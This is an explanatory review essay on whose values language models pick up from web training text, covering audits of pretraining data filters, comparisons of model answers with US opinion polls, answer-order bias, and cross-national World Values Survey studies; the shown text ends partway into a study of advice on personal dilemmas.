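# Whose values do language models absorb from web text? The case made by AI ethicists and social scientists

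## The claim about human values and the objection from web text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its development, the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, and will write a kind letter or a cruel one depending on how the text begins. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and preference training, in which people or other models judge which of several answers is better. The best-known kind of preference training is reinforcement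 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Elicitation means using prompts or post-training to bring out something a model has already learned, rather than teaching it something new. Some writers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want, think human values may be among the things models have already learned. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave an early version of this view in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He argued that a system that predicts people well must contain some model of what people value. He gave about a 70% chance that learning to predict leaves this model in a simple form that later training could use, much as some image networks represent "tree" in a handful of neurons. He thought the hard part was getting later training to pick out the values and use them, and he gave that only a 10 to 20% chance, which put the whole path at about 10%.

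*Alignment By Default?*, published by Cosmos Institute in April 2026, makes a more confident version of the claim. It argues that human writing is full of promises, accusations and excuses, and that a model cannot predict such writing well without picking up the norms behind it. On this account, pretraining leaves a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what counts as a reasonable answer, and post-training selects within it. The paper adds that models "inherit all of us", including bad habits such as cutting corners.

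AI ethicists and social scientists dispute the word "all". Some people write far more of the web than others, so if a model absorbs values from text, it absorbs those of particular groups. Even if elicitation worked well, it would bring out those groups' values.

### Four steps from the population to the training text

The best-known statement of the objection is section 4 of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). They dispute the assumption that a very large collection of text must be representative. Their concern is with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers take their pretraining text. They describe a series of selection steps between the population and the training data, and argue that each step favours what they call the hegemonic viewpoint, the outlook of socially dominant groups.

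Internet access is uneven, so young people and people in developed countries contribute more than their share of web text. Developers then draw on sites with narrower groups of users. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2, its 2019 model, by following links that Reddit users had posted. A 2016 Pew survey found that 67% of Reddit users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Women and girls make up 8.8 to 15% of contributors to Wikipedia, another standard source, according to surveys.

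Web text also depends on who stays on a platform. Bender and colleagues cite an ethnographic study of Twitter that documented cases in which people who received death threats lost their accounts, while the accounts that sent the threats remained. People who find a platform hostile write less there or leave, and the platform gradually comes to suit the remaining users better.

Those who leave may form a community elsewhere, but a crawler finds pages by following links, and few links point to a small community. The paper's example is a circle of older bloggers who wrote at length about age discrimination. A crawl is less likely to reach them than a popular site where other people joke about the old.

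Filtering is the last step. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out the Common Crawl pages that most resembled Wikipedia articles, books and pages linked from Reddit. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, discarded every page that contained any word from a list of about 400 "dirty" or "naughty" words. Most of the list concerns sex, but it includes words such as "twink", which gay men use for one another, so the rule removes both pornography and pages that LGBTQ people wrote for themselves.

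The evidence for these steps is uneven. The percentages for Reddit and Wikipedia describe participation on two sites, and the points about harassment and crawling rest on case studies, with no estimate of how much text is missing. Dodge, Sap and colleagues later traced a sample of 175,000 C4 pages in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03%, though tens of millions of people in each country speak English. Server location is a poor guide to where an author is, since a blogger in Lagos may well rent space in Virginia, so the true imbalance is probably smaller.

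### What the filters remove

Filtering is the easiest step to test, because a researcher can run a filter and look at what it removes. Bender and colleagues described the losses from GPT-3's filter as "unmeasured (and thus unknown)". Several groups have since measured similar losses.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the word list. They sorted documents by dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran the same word list and three other filters on English sentences from a 2024 crawl that mention a gender or a region of origin. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to identify where the creators were and what they did,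 and ran ten filters on another page from each site. One filter was the set of rules on length, repetition and symbols that DeepMind wrote for its model Gopher.

| Filter and material | Share removed or flagged | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| C4 word list, whole documents | African American English 42%; Hispanic-aligned English 32%; White-aligned English 6.2%; other 7.2% | Dodge and colleagues |
| Same word list, sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged | Transgender mentions 76.8%, cisgender 48.5%; women 61.4%, men 47.3% | Stranisci and colleagues |
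| Gopher rules, web pages | Eastern Asia 31%, Southern Asia 30%, Northern Europe 26%; organisations 28.3%, individuals 25.9% | Lucy and colleagues |

The dialect figures are the most striking, but later work has also weakened them the most. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language to read C4 documents that the same dialect model had picked out. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the documents about which the model was least sure, but in only 23.0% of those about which it was most sure. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. So the 42% describes documents that the model labels African American English, and a large part of them are not in the dialect. Some of what the list removed was also no loss, since the readers judged more of the unfiltered texts than of the filtered ones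 to be stereotyped or unfit for a model to produce.

The word list is still crude. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the excluded documents by topic and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be excluded than those that mentioned any other identity they checked. In a sample of excluded documents that they read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, though most were at least one of the two.

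Stranisci and colleagues' rates also need care because they apply only to sentences that at least one filter had flagged. They do not mean that the list removes three quarters of all writing about transgender people. The filters disagreed with one another. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of the Central American mentions in this set, while the toxicity classifier behind Dolma, a newer open corpus, flagged 8.1%. A slur lexicon flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. The study also reports that human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged, but this figure comes from two students reading 500 sentences, in a sample that deliberately included extra cases of disagreement.

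Unlike word lists, quality classifiers score a page by its resemblance to approved sources. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. The individual effects were modest, with a doubling of the median home value in a school's area associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score. All the school and neighbourhood variables together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered far more, and an opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points above one about food. The scores did not separate reliable news outlets from unreliable ones, so they do not measure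 accuracy.

Lucy and colleagues also found that topic was the stronger influence on quality scores. Contrary to the expected pattern, pages by individuals survived more often than pages by organisations, and a country's wealth had no significant relation to its scores. The tools that check whether a page is in English caused the clearest regional loss. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, often because the page mixed English with another language or was full of local names. Asian pages still scored lowest for quality after the researchers allowed for topic.

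Deas and colleagues tested 16 more recent filters and found that 13 were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language. They used the same doubtful dialect model to choose the texts for that comparison, so some of the gap may reflect junk pages. Documents that the model labels African American Language make up 0.11% of C4 without the word list and 0.07% with it. The list cuts the share by more than a third, but it was already tiny. Other filters had already run by then, but Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources, which nobody has measured well, matters more than the filtering.

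### From who writes to what they think

The audits support much of the chain as an account of whose text gets into the training data. But the objection also says that the surviving text carries the views of dominant groups, and Bender and colleagues mostly infer this from who the writers are. Their strongest claim is about US and UK English, where they say that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the population. They do not count such views in either the data or the population.

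The inference is less reliable than it looks, as surveys of Reddit's users show. Gururangan and colleagues cite figures for the same year that differ slightly from those above, with 71% of users male and 59% aged 18 to 29. They add that 43% called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. Someone who knew only the users' sex and age might expect misogyny in the pages they link to, while someone who knew only their politics might expect the reverse.

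Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured political views directly in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They drew between 200,000 and 500,000 documents from each of four English pretraining corpora, left out code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% of documents had a political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, by ratios from 1.66 to 2.55. The labelling missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true tilt may be larger. A separate check on three of the corpora, which used only the known leanings of news outlets, also showed a left-leaning tilt.

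This result fits poorly with the objection's prediction about white supremacist and misogynistic views, although a left-right scale does not measure racism or sexism directly. It fits well with the broader claim that training text represents some groups more than others. Gururangan and colleagues found that school newspapers from rich, urban or Democratic-leaning counties tended to score higher on the GPT-3 filter. Educated urban professionals also belong to a dominant group, and "hegemonic" can describe both them and white supremacists, so the word is too loose to predict what a model will have absorbed.

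Counts of extreme material do not by themselves show whether extremists are overrepresented in web text. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) classified pages from three web collections and put 4.1% of Common Crawl in their toxic categories, mostly for sexual content, with 0.24% under ideological harm. To show overrepresentation, one would have to compare that last share with the share of people who hold such views, and with how much they write.

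The views a model expresses may also differ from those in its training text. Bender and colleagues, who hold that language models handle linguistic form without access to meaning, did not ask any model opinion questions in this part of their paper. A model trained on a hundred liberal columns and forty conservative ones can continue either kind, and the proportions alone do not determine how it will answer a question asked without context. Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between the stances in a corpus and those of the model trained on it, but they covered only eight policy issues and say that the result does not establish cause. Giving models opinion polls tests their views more directly.

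### Value-lock and the case for curation

Bender and colleagues also warn that social movements change how people talk about an issue, while a model trained on text from before the change keeps the older language. They call this risk "value-lock", because technology that relies on such a model reinforces "older, less-inclusive understandings". As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and created or revised articles about earlier cases. A model trained on Wikipedia text from before then would not reflect these changes.

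The argument relied on the premise that computing was so expensive that even large corporations, they wrote, probably could not retrain their models often enough to keep up with social change. That premise has not held, because developers now replace their leading models within months and recent text is easy to obtain. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026), for example, used Common Crawl archives from 2008 to early 2026. Value-lock in its original form, in which society changes while one ageing model stays in place, no longer describes the industry.

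A newly trained model may still lag behind changes in how people speak, because last year's pages are a small part of the accumulated web it trains on. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92% of the pages in C4, which comes from an April 2019 crawl, dated from 2011 to 2019, and some were up to twenty years old. Ceron and colleagues' corpora date from 2020 to 2025, and their stances on the eight issues were nearly the same in direction, with an average correlation of 0.96. This could mean that old text outweighs new, but it could equally mean that public argument about welfare or migration did not shift much in five years. Nobody has yet shown how long a new way of speaking takes to reach new models. Retraining also does not address another worry in the same passage, that the press ignores many peaceful movements and so little text about them exists for models to learn from.

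Bender and colleagues propose choosing what goes into a training set instead of taking everything and filtering it afterwards. They want developers to seek out communities that the web underrepresents, with oral history as one example of how to do so, to budget for documentation from the start, and to collect only as much text as they can document. Some developers took up the criticism. The 2022 report on *BLOOM*, a large multilingual model, repeats it and adds that crawling usually loses the record of who wrote what.

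The industry instead built larger datasets. FineWeb and its multilingual companion FineWeb-2, two widely used open collections, together hold 30.9 billion documents. Al Ghussin and colleagues tried to identify each document's region from its web address and could assign one to 25.61% of the documents. Even those labels are weak evidence of where an author lives. This is close to what the 2021 paper called documentation debt, in which a dataset is too large to document after the fact.

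Curation has meanwhile become routine, but for a different purpose. FineWeb-Edu keeps only the pages that a classifier rates as educational, roughly 10% of FineWeb in its strict version and 33% in its looser one. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model trained on both. Of the datasets Deas and colleagues studied, FineWeb-Edu had the lowest share of African American Language, at 0.0009% of documents compared with 0.03% in FineWeb. Selecting for textbook prose improves scores on exam-like tests but narrows the range of people whose writing is included.

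Adding more text from a neglected group would not be enough either. Of the C4 texts in which Deas and colleagues' readers found features of African American Language, they judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be human writing, and some came from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the documents that the dialect model had picked out of C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. Adding more of this material would give a model more of a caricature, so Deas and colleagues want speakers of the dialect involved in choosing the sources.

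## US opinion polls given to language models

Opinion polls are useful for judging whose views a model reflects, because pollsters have already asked thousands of people about issues such as guns and abortion and recorded who gave which answer. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, designed the comparison that most later work copies or criticises. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. The questions cover topics such as gun laws, trust in scientists and whether respondents trust their spouse with money. Pew also records each respondent's age, income, religion and party. The researchers used these records to calculate an opinion distribution, the share of answers on each option, for the US public and for 60 overlapping groups within it, such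 as Democrats, Mormons and widowed people.

They then put the questions to models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They report testing nine models but list eight. Four of these were base models, including the original GPT-3. The other four had some post-training, and the most recent of them was OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

### How a poll question becomes a score

The prompt contains a question, its options labelled A, B, C and so on, and the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the researchers could read off the probabilities of the answer letters without having the model write anything. They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100%. If a model assigns 30% to A, 10% to B and the rest to other words, its opinion distribution is 75% A and 25% B. The researchers left out the option of refusing to answer and compared refusal rates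 separately.

To compare two distributions they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how many options along, to turn one distribution into the other. It takes account of the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is one step away, and a model that answers "not at all" is three steps away. With W for the distance and N for the number of options, the alignment score is:

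score = 1 − W / (N − 1), averaged over all questions

A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the greatest possible mismatch. In the example, the first model would score 0.67 and the second 0. The score measures representativeness when the prompt contains only the question, and steerability when the prompt also tells the model to answer as a member of the group it is being compared with.

### What the first models answered

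All 60 groups were closer to the general public in their opinions than any model was. Some difference is expected because each group is part of the public, but the gap was large. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The base models from both companies gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the models had learned from similar pools of internet writers. The match with these groups is hard to reconcile with Bender and colleagues' account of web text, in which young people and socially dominant groups write more than their share. Every model's answers matched poorly with those of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers, which fits that account better.

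OpenAI's tuned models gave answers closest to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models, so post-training does not always produce this shift.

The answers of text-davinci-003 were also unlike those of any real group. It typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option, whereas people disagree even within a party. Its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%. When the researchers replaced each group's answers with the most common one, the model matched liberals and moderates closely. Comparing only majority views would therefore have made it look highly representative of Democrats. On religion, however, its answers were closest to those of conservatives.

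To test whether models could be steered to answer like a particular group, the researchers chose 22 groups and 500 questions on which those groups often disagree. They gave the group's identity in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, and as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question, they kept the version closest to the group's real answers. This overstates how well the models can be steered, because nobody could pick the best version without already knowing those answers. Even so, all the models except the smallest improved only modestly. Scores tended to rise by a similar amount for every group, so the groups that a model had matched poorly before steering remained behind.

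### The pull of the letter A

A model may give the letter "A" a high probability for reasons unrelated to the option beside it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this with 43 models and 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. Census questions are useful here because people's answers are spread much more evenly on some questions than on others. About half of respondents are female, for example, but very few gave birth in the past year. The base models' answers to these two questions were almost equally spread out. How evenly a model's answers were spread depended on its size and hardly at all on the question.

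The researchers then presented the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many. A model that responded only to content would give each letter the same average probability. None of the models did, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer gave far too much probability to "A". Swapping the order of "male" and "female" would change the population implied by GPT-2's answers from mostly male to mostly female. When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", small models favoured "I" instead. "A" and "I" are both common first words in English sentences, so the bias probably comes from word frequency.

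Averaging over all the orders removes the bias. If a model always gives 80% to "A", whatever option A says, it will answer 80% male in one order and 20% male in the other, which averages to 50%. An even result like this means that the content of the options made no difference, not that the model expressed a balanced view. After this adjustment, the base models of every size gave almost perfectly even answers to every question.

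### Why even answers seem to match some groups

A model that always gives every option equal probability will score better against some groups than others. In an invented question with four options, the model gives each option 25%, while one group answers 30/25/25/20%. To match the group's answers, 5% of the probability has to move three steps, from the last option to the first, so W is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. Dividing by 3 gives 0.05, and the score is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

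A second group answers 70/20/10/0%. Now 45% has to move from the second option to the first, 40% from the third to the second, and 25% from the fourth to the third, so W is 1.10 and the score is 0.63. The model appears to represent the first group far better than the second, even though it has no opinion.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern when they reran the Pew polls. All the models they tested were closer to answers spread evenly across the options than to the answers of any of the 60 groups, and they most closely matched the groups whose own answers were most even. Within their categories, these were low-income people, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. People over 65 and widowed people were the furthest from even. These are the same groups that Santurkar and colleagues had found base models to match best and worst, so the result can be explained without considering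 who writes on the web.

Santurkar and colleagues had checked for order effects by shuffling the answer options. Scores were slightly lower, but the ranking of models and groups was much the same. The check is little reassurance for base models, because a model that spreads its probability evenly across the options gets the same score in any order.

### How far the challenge reaches tuned models

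The evidence on tuned models is less clear. In the census test, their answers varied more from question to question than those of base models, but were usually still spread more evenly across the options than people's answers. GPT-4 came closest to the census figures, but it was closer to them than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. An even split is reasonable, though, for a question such as "What is this person's sex?", because the model has no person to describe. The Pew rerun is better evidence about opinions, but because of the cost it left out OpenAI's models, the ones that Santurkar and colleagues had found to be liberal.

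Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the liberal shift could also result from order and letter bias. On the Pew questions, three large tuned Llama models from Meta broke the pattern when the options stayed in their usual order. The researchers still conclude that evenness explains all their models' scores once the order varies.

For OpenAI's models this explanation is weak. Moderates give more even answers than liberals do, so even answers would have placed these models nearest to moderates. The shift also remained when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options across 1,498 questions, which would have kept a strong preference for one letter from favouring liberals. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) adds evidence from GPT-3.5-Turbo, another tuned OpenAI model, which, when steered towards particular groups, failed most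 often on the questions that divided people most evenly. A model that answered evenly would have done best on those questions.

### Letters and order in newer models

Order bias has shrunk in the largest models but has not disappeared. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judgment questions with the options in random order. On one set of five-option questions, each position received 18 to 22% of the answers, close to the 20% expected without order bias. On one set of two-option questions, the OpenAI model chose the second option 62% of the time. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in recent models, but effects of up to 23 percentage points in GPT-5-mini.

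Small models remain unreliable. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) put 158 of the Pew questions, all about gender, to three tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Both the order of the options and the form of the question changed the results substantially. Mistral's model was the closest to the public when it chose from a list or answered freely, but the furthest when it rated statements on a scale. Google's Gemma showed the reverse. Part of this reversal comes from how the researchers converted ratings into opinion distributions, but a study that used only one format would still have picked a model that was not the most representative in another.

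*Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared ways of getting survey answers from language models and found that, in tuned models, the probabilities of the answer letters matched human groups poorly. Asking the model to state a distribution in words and numbers worked better.

### A repetition in free text

The closest repetition on recent models does not use answer letters. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) put 59 Pew questions about the economy to three pairs of open models, each pair consisting of a base model and its tuned counterpart. They presented the questions to the base models as an interview transcript and instructed the tuned models to answer as a survey participant. Each model wrote 100 free-text answers per question without seeing the options, and another language model then matched the answers to the options. In a separate test, they asked models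 to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each option. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took part only in that test.

The table shows some of their distances converted into Santurkar and colleagues' score. The prompt named the group in every row except the first. The first column shows the score a model would get by choosing each answer option equally often on every question.

| Group | Even answers | Olmo 3 32B base, free text | Olmo 3.1 32B tuned, free text | Claude Opus 4.6, direct estimate |
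|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Democrats | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Republicans | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Very liberal | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Very conservative | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Answers spread evenly across the options score 0.82 when compared with the public's, so a score that high does not show agreement. They also score higher when compared with Republicans' answers than with Democrats', at least on these economic questions. A model with no opinions would therefore look conservative here, which makes evenly spread answers a still less likely source of the liberal lean that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's models.

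The base model's answers are closer to people's than evenly split answers would be in every row, though only slightly for Republicans and the very conservative. The same was true in 20 of 21 comparisons across all three base models and seven conditions. The near-even answers that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found therefore seem to come largely from the multiple-choice format. For example, Qwen3-14B, one of the three models, gave close to even answers when the researchers took them from the option letters, but its answers were closer to people's when it wrote freely.

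The gain is limited. On a measure that gives no credit for landing near the right option, the base models beat answers spread evenly across the options in only 11 of 21 comparisons. The matching is also imperfect. The model used for it gave the same match as a human reader for 74% of a sample of 200 answers, and on average it could not use 13 to 21% of the base models' answers.

Grief-Albert and colleagues steered the models towards six groups but did not report which groups the models resembled without steering. So the free-text results show that base models have learned something about American opinion, but they do not give a better ranking of groups than the old one. Other researchers could repeat that ranking and score an empty model alongside the real ones. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) did something similar with European survey data, using an artificial model that always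 chose the middle of the scale. The way groups use the scale could not account for the main patterns there, though it may have affected some groups' scores.

### Steering today

Newer tuned models still produce simulated groups whose members agree with each other more than real Americans do. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6-sol the profiles of 256 invented Americans and had it choose between two positions on each of five issues as each person. On four of the issues, at least 97% chose the same side. All 256 favoured the first position on environmental regulation, for example, compared with 61% of people in Pew's survey. The average gap between the simulated and survey results was 33 percentage points. The older GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better, with a gap of 28 points.

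Letter bias cannot explain this result, because the positions had no labels and appeared in random order. The researchers set the model to give its most probable answer each time, which could make agreement look stronger, but allowing more variation in the larger Korean part of the study did not change the gap.

Asking a model directly for an estimate of a group's answers gives different results, as the last column of the table suggests. Gong, Sanders and Schneier compared this method with role-play on 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026). They had GPT-4o-mini play a member of each of 20 groups, 20 times per question, and also asked it once for the group's distribution of answers. The direct estimate was closer to the real answers in 77% of cases, while the role-played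 answers were far too alike. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), the frontier models Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did well at similar estimates for Europe, getting the direction of about 79 to 83% of group differences right.

Poor steering is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to learn what a group thinks. A tuned model can estimate fairly well how Republicans divide on a tax and still write a hundred nearly identical Republican answers. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' free-text test, tuned models exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their true size, while base models shrank them to about 70%. The researchers suggest that a tuned model answers as an assistant playing a citizen, and that the assistant's single character limits the range of citizens it can play. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that post-training just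 makes all output less varied, and they cannot tell from their data which is correct.

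## Cross-national surveys given to language models

American polls can show which Americans a model resembles, but they cover only one country. In 2010 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and two colleagues criticised psychologists for drawing conclusions about all humans from a narrow set of people, often North American students. They called the societies these people come from WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. By world standards, people in these societies tend to be individualistic and trusting of strangers, and less inclined to defer to authority, conform or put their local group first. If most web text comes from these societies, a model that learns from it may pick up an outlook that most people do not share.

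*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), which Henrich also co-wrote, treated an OpenAI model as one more country in the World Values Survey, a recurring international survey of values and beliefs. The human answers came from 94,278 people in 65 nations, surveyed between 2017 and 2022. The researchers asked the model each question 1,000 times, to get a sample about as large as a country's, and kept 262 variables for analysis. The main text calls the model only "GPT", but the working paper appeared in September 2023, so the model was no newer than GPT-4.

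### One more country in the survey

When the researchers grouped countries by the overall similarity of their answers, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away. Uruguay is a Spanish-speaking country of about 3.5 million people, who cannot have written much of the training text, so the country closest to a model is not necessarily where its values came from.

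The best-known figure in the paper is a correlation of -0.70. To compute it, the researchers first correlated GPT's average answers with each nation's average answers across all the variables. If GPT scores high where Germans score high and low where they score low, the number for Germany is close to 1. The researchers then correlated these numbers for 49 nations with a published measure of each nation's cultural distance from the United States. The result means that GPT's answers tend to match those of a nation's people less closely as that distance grows. The figure comes from the survey answers, although the paper's abstract attaches it to cognitive tasks.

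National wealth tracked the match even more closely. The correlation was 0.85 with both income per person and the UN's Human Development Index, and 0.69 with the share of people online. Wealth and development therefore describe the people GPT resembled at least as well as cultural closeness to Americans does. The lower figure for internet use is only weak evidence against the idea that the resemblance comes from web text, because the share of people online does not measure how much a country's people write.

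GPT was not a typical member of the WEIRD group either. As a check, the researchers reduced the 262 variables to fewer dimensions, ordered by how much of the variation each captures. On the first two, which account for 34.3% of the variation together, GPT was again near WEIRD countries. On the third and fourth it was an outlier from all the human populations, which the source of its training text cannot explain by itself.

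The 1,000 repetitions are also less like a national sample than they appear. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, compare the method to asking one participant the same question over and over. They gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire on morality 1,000 times, with the settings that produce the most varied answers, and its answers still varied 43 to 121 times less than people's. The low variation has little effect on the correlation of -0.70, which uses only averages, but it means that the analysis treats something like a single respondent as a country.

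### Word triads and the average person

Atari and colleagues also gave GPT two tasks from cultural psychology. In the first, a person sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picks the two most closely related. Psychologists call it analytic thinking to pair hair with beard, because they are the same kind of thing, and holistic thinking to pair hair with shampoo, because they go together in use. People in WEIRD societies choose the analytic pair more often. The researchers used 20 such triads and queried GPT 1,100 times. Of 31 human populations, its answers were closest to those from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The human data are weaker here than in the values survey, because participants in all but one of the populations took the test on a research website.

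The second task usually asks people to complete sentences that begin "I am". People in WEIRD societies tend to name personal traits, such as being hard-working, while people elsewhere more often name family ties and social roles. The researchers instead asked GPT to list ten ways "an average person" might identify themselves, and it mostly gave personal traits. These answers reflect GPT's picture of people more than its own outlook, and that picture is wrong for most of the world.

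### Positions on the cultural map

Several later studies use the cultural map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from values surveys. The map turns answers to ten questions, about subjects such as God, abortion, trust and national pride, into two coordinates. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress personal freedom, well-being and tolerance. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values.

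Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on a map of 107 countries and territories. The models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. It was also only 0.21 from Andorra, which has produced even less of the web's text than Uruguay. The prompt told the models to answer as "an average human being", so a Western answer is partly a mistake about what most people think, as in the "I am" task.

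When the prompt instead described someone born and living in a particular country, GPT-4o's average distance from the real countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan it fell from 4.10 to 0.36, so the model had evidently learned much about how Jordanians answer but did not use it by default. For 29% of countries, however, naming the country did not improve the match or made it worse. The distance from Finland, for example, rose from 0.20 to 2.43. In an interview with MacAndrew (2026), *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, Atari described conflicting early results, in which models were mostly right about moral values in the United States, Belgium and Germany but often wrong about Egypt and Turkey. It is therefore unsettled how well prompting can bring out non-Western values.

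Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how stable such map positions are. Nine of their 12 models were small open ones, and the others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT refused to rate its national pride, so these two open models had no position. The other ten all landed in the self-expression half of the map, but four of them were on its traditional side, whereas most Western democracies are on the secular side.

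For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise in the answers with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation on repeating the prompt + variation on rewording it) / spread of average answers across models

On abortion, which the models rated from 1 to 10, Google's small Gemma 2 had variations of 1.66 and 0.90, while the spread across models was 1.46. Its ratio was about 1.8. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 cases where it could be calculated. The study did not vary the order of the answer options, which also sways small models, so the true noise could be larger.

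This is a serious concern for anyone who wants to rank models by culture. It weakens the claim that models lean Western much less, because the ratio compares models with one another, not with countries. If all 12 models gave Norwegian answers with a little noise, the ratios would be high even though the models did lean Western.

Nguyen and Ahmad kept the questions fixed and changed the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or blunt. This moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 map units, about the distance between GPT-4o and the average country in Tao and colleagues' study. Mistral moved the most, and one of the Qwen models moved by only 0.11. On average, both tones pushed the models further towards self-expression and secular values, so a different tone would probably not have removed their lean towards those values.

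*The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 frontier models in 2026. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes its article at length. Most of the models were in the secular and self-expressive quarter of the map, generally further out than the countries there. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was also high on self-expression but much more traditional. A model's position had little to do with its developer's home country. The investor Tunguz (2026) pointed out that GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were almost in the same place, while DeepSeek R1 and a later model from the same company were far apart. The distances between particular models may well change with the wording of the prompt, but it would take a large shift to move most of them out of the secular and self-expressive quarter.

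### Advice on personal dilemmas

A model's survey answers may not predict the advice it gives. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or give up a career after a wedding. The prompts represented users from ten countries and were written in English or the local language. Some added a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (advice that puts the group first) to 5 (advice that puts the individual first).

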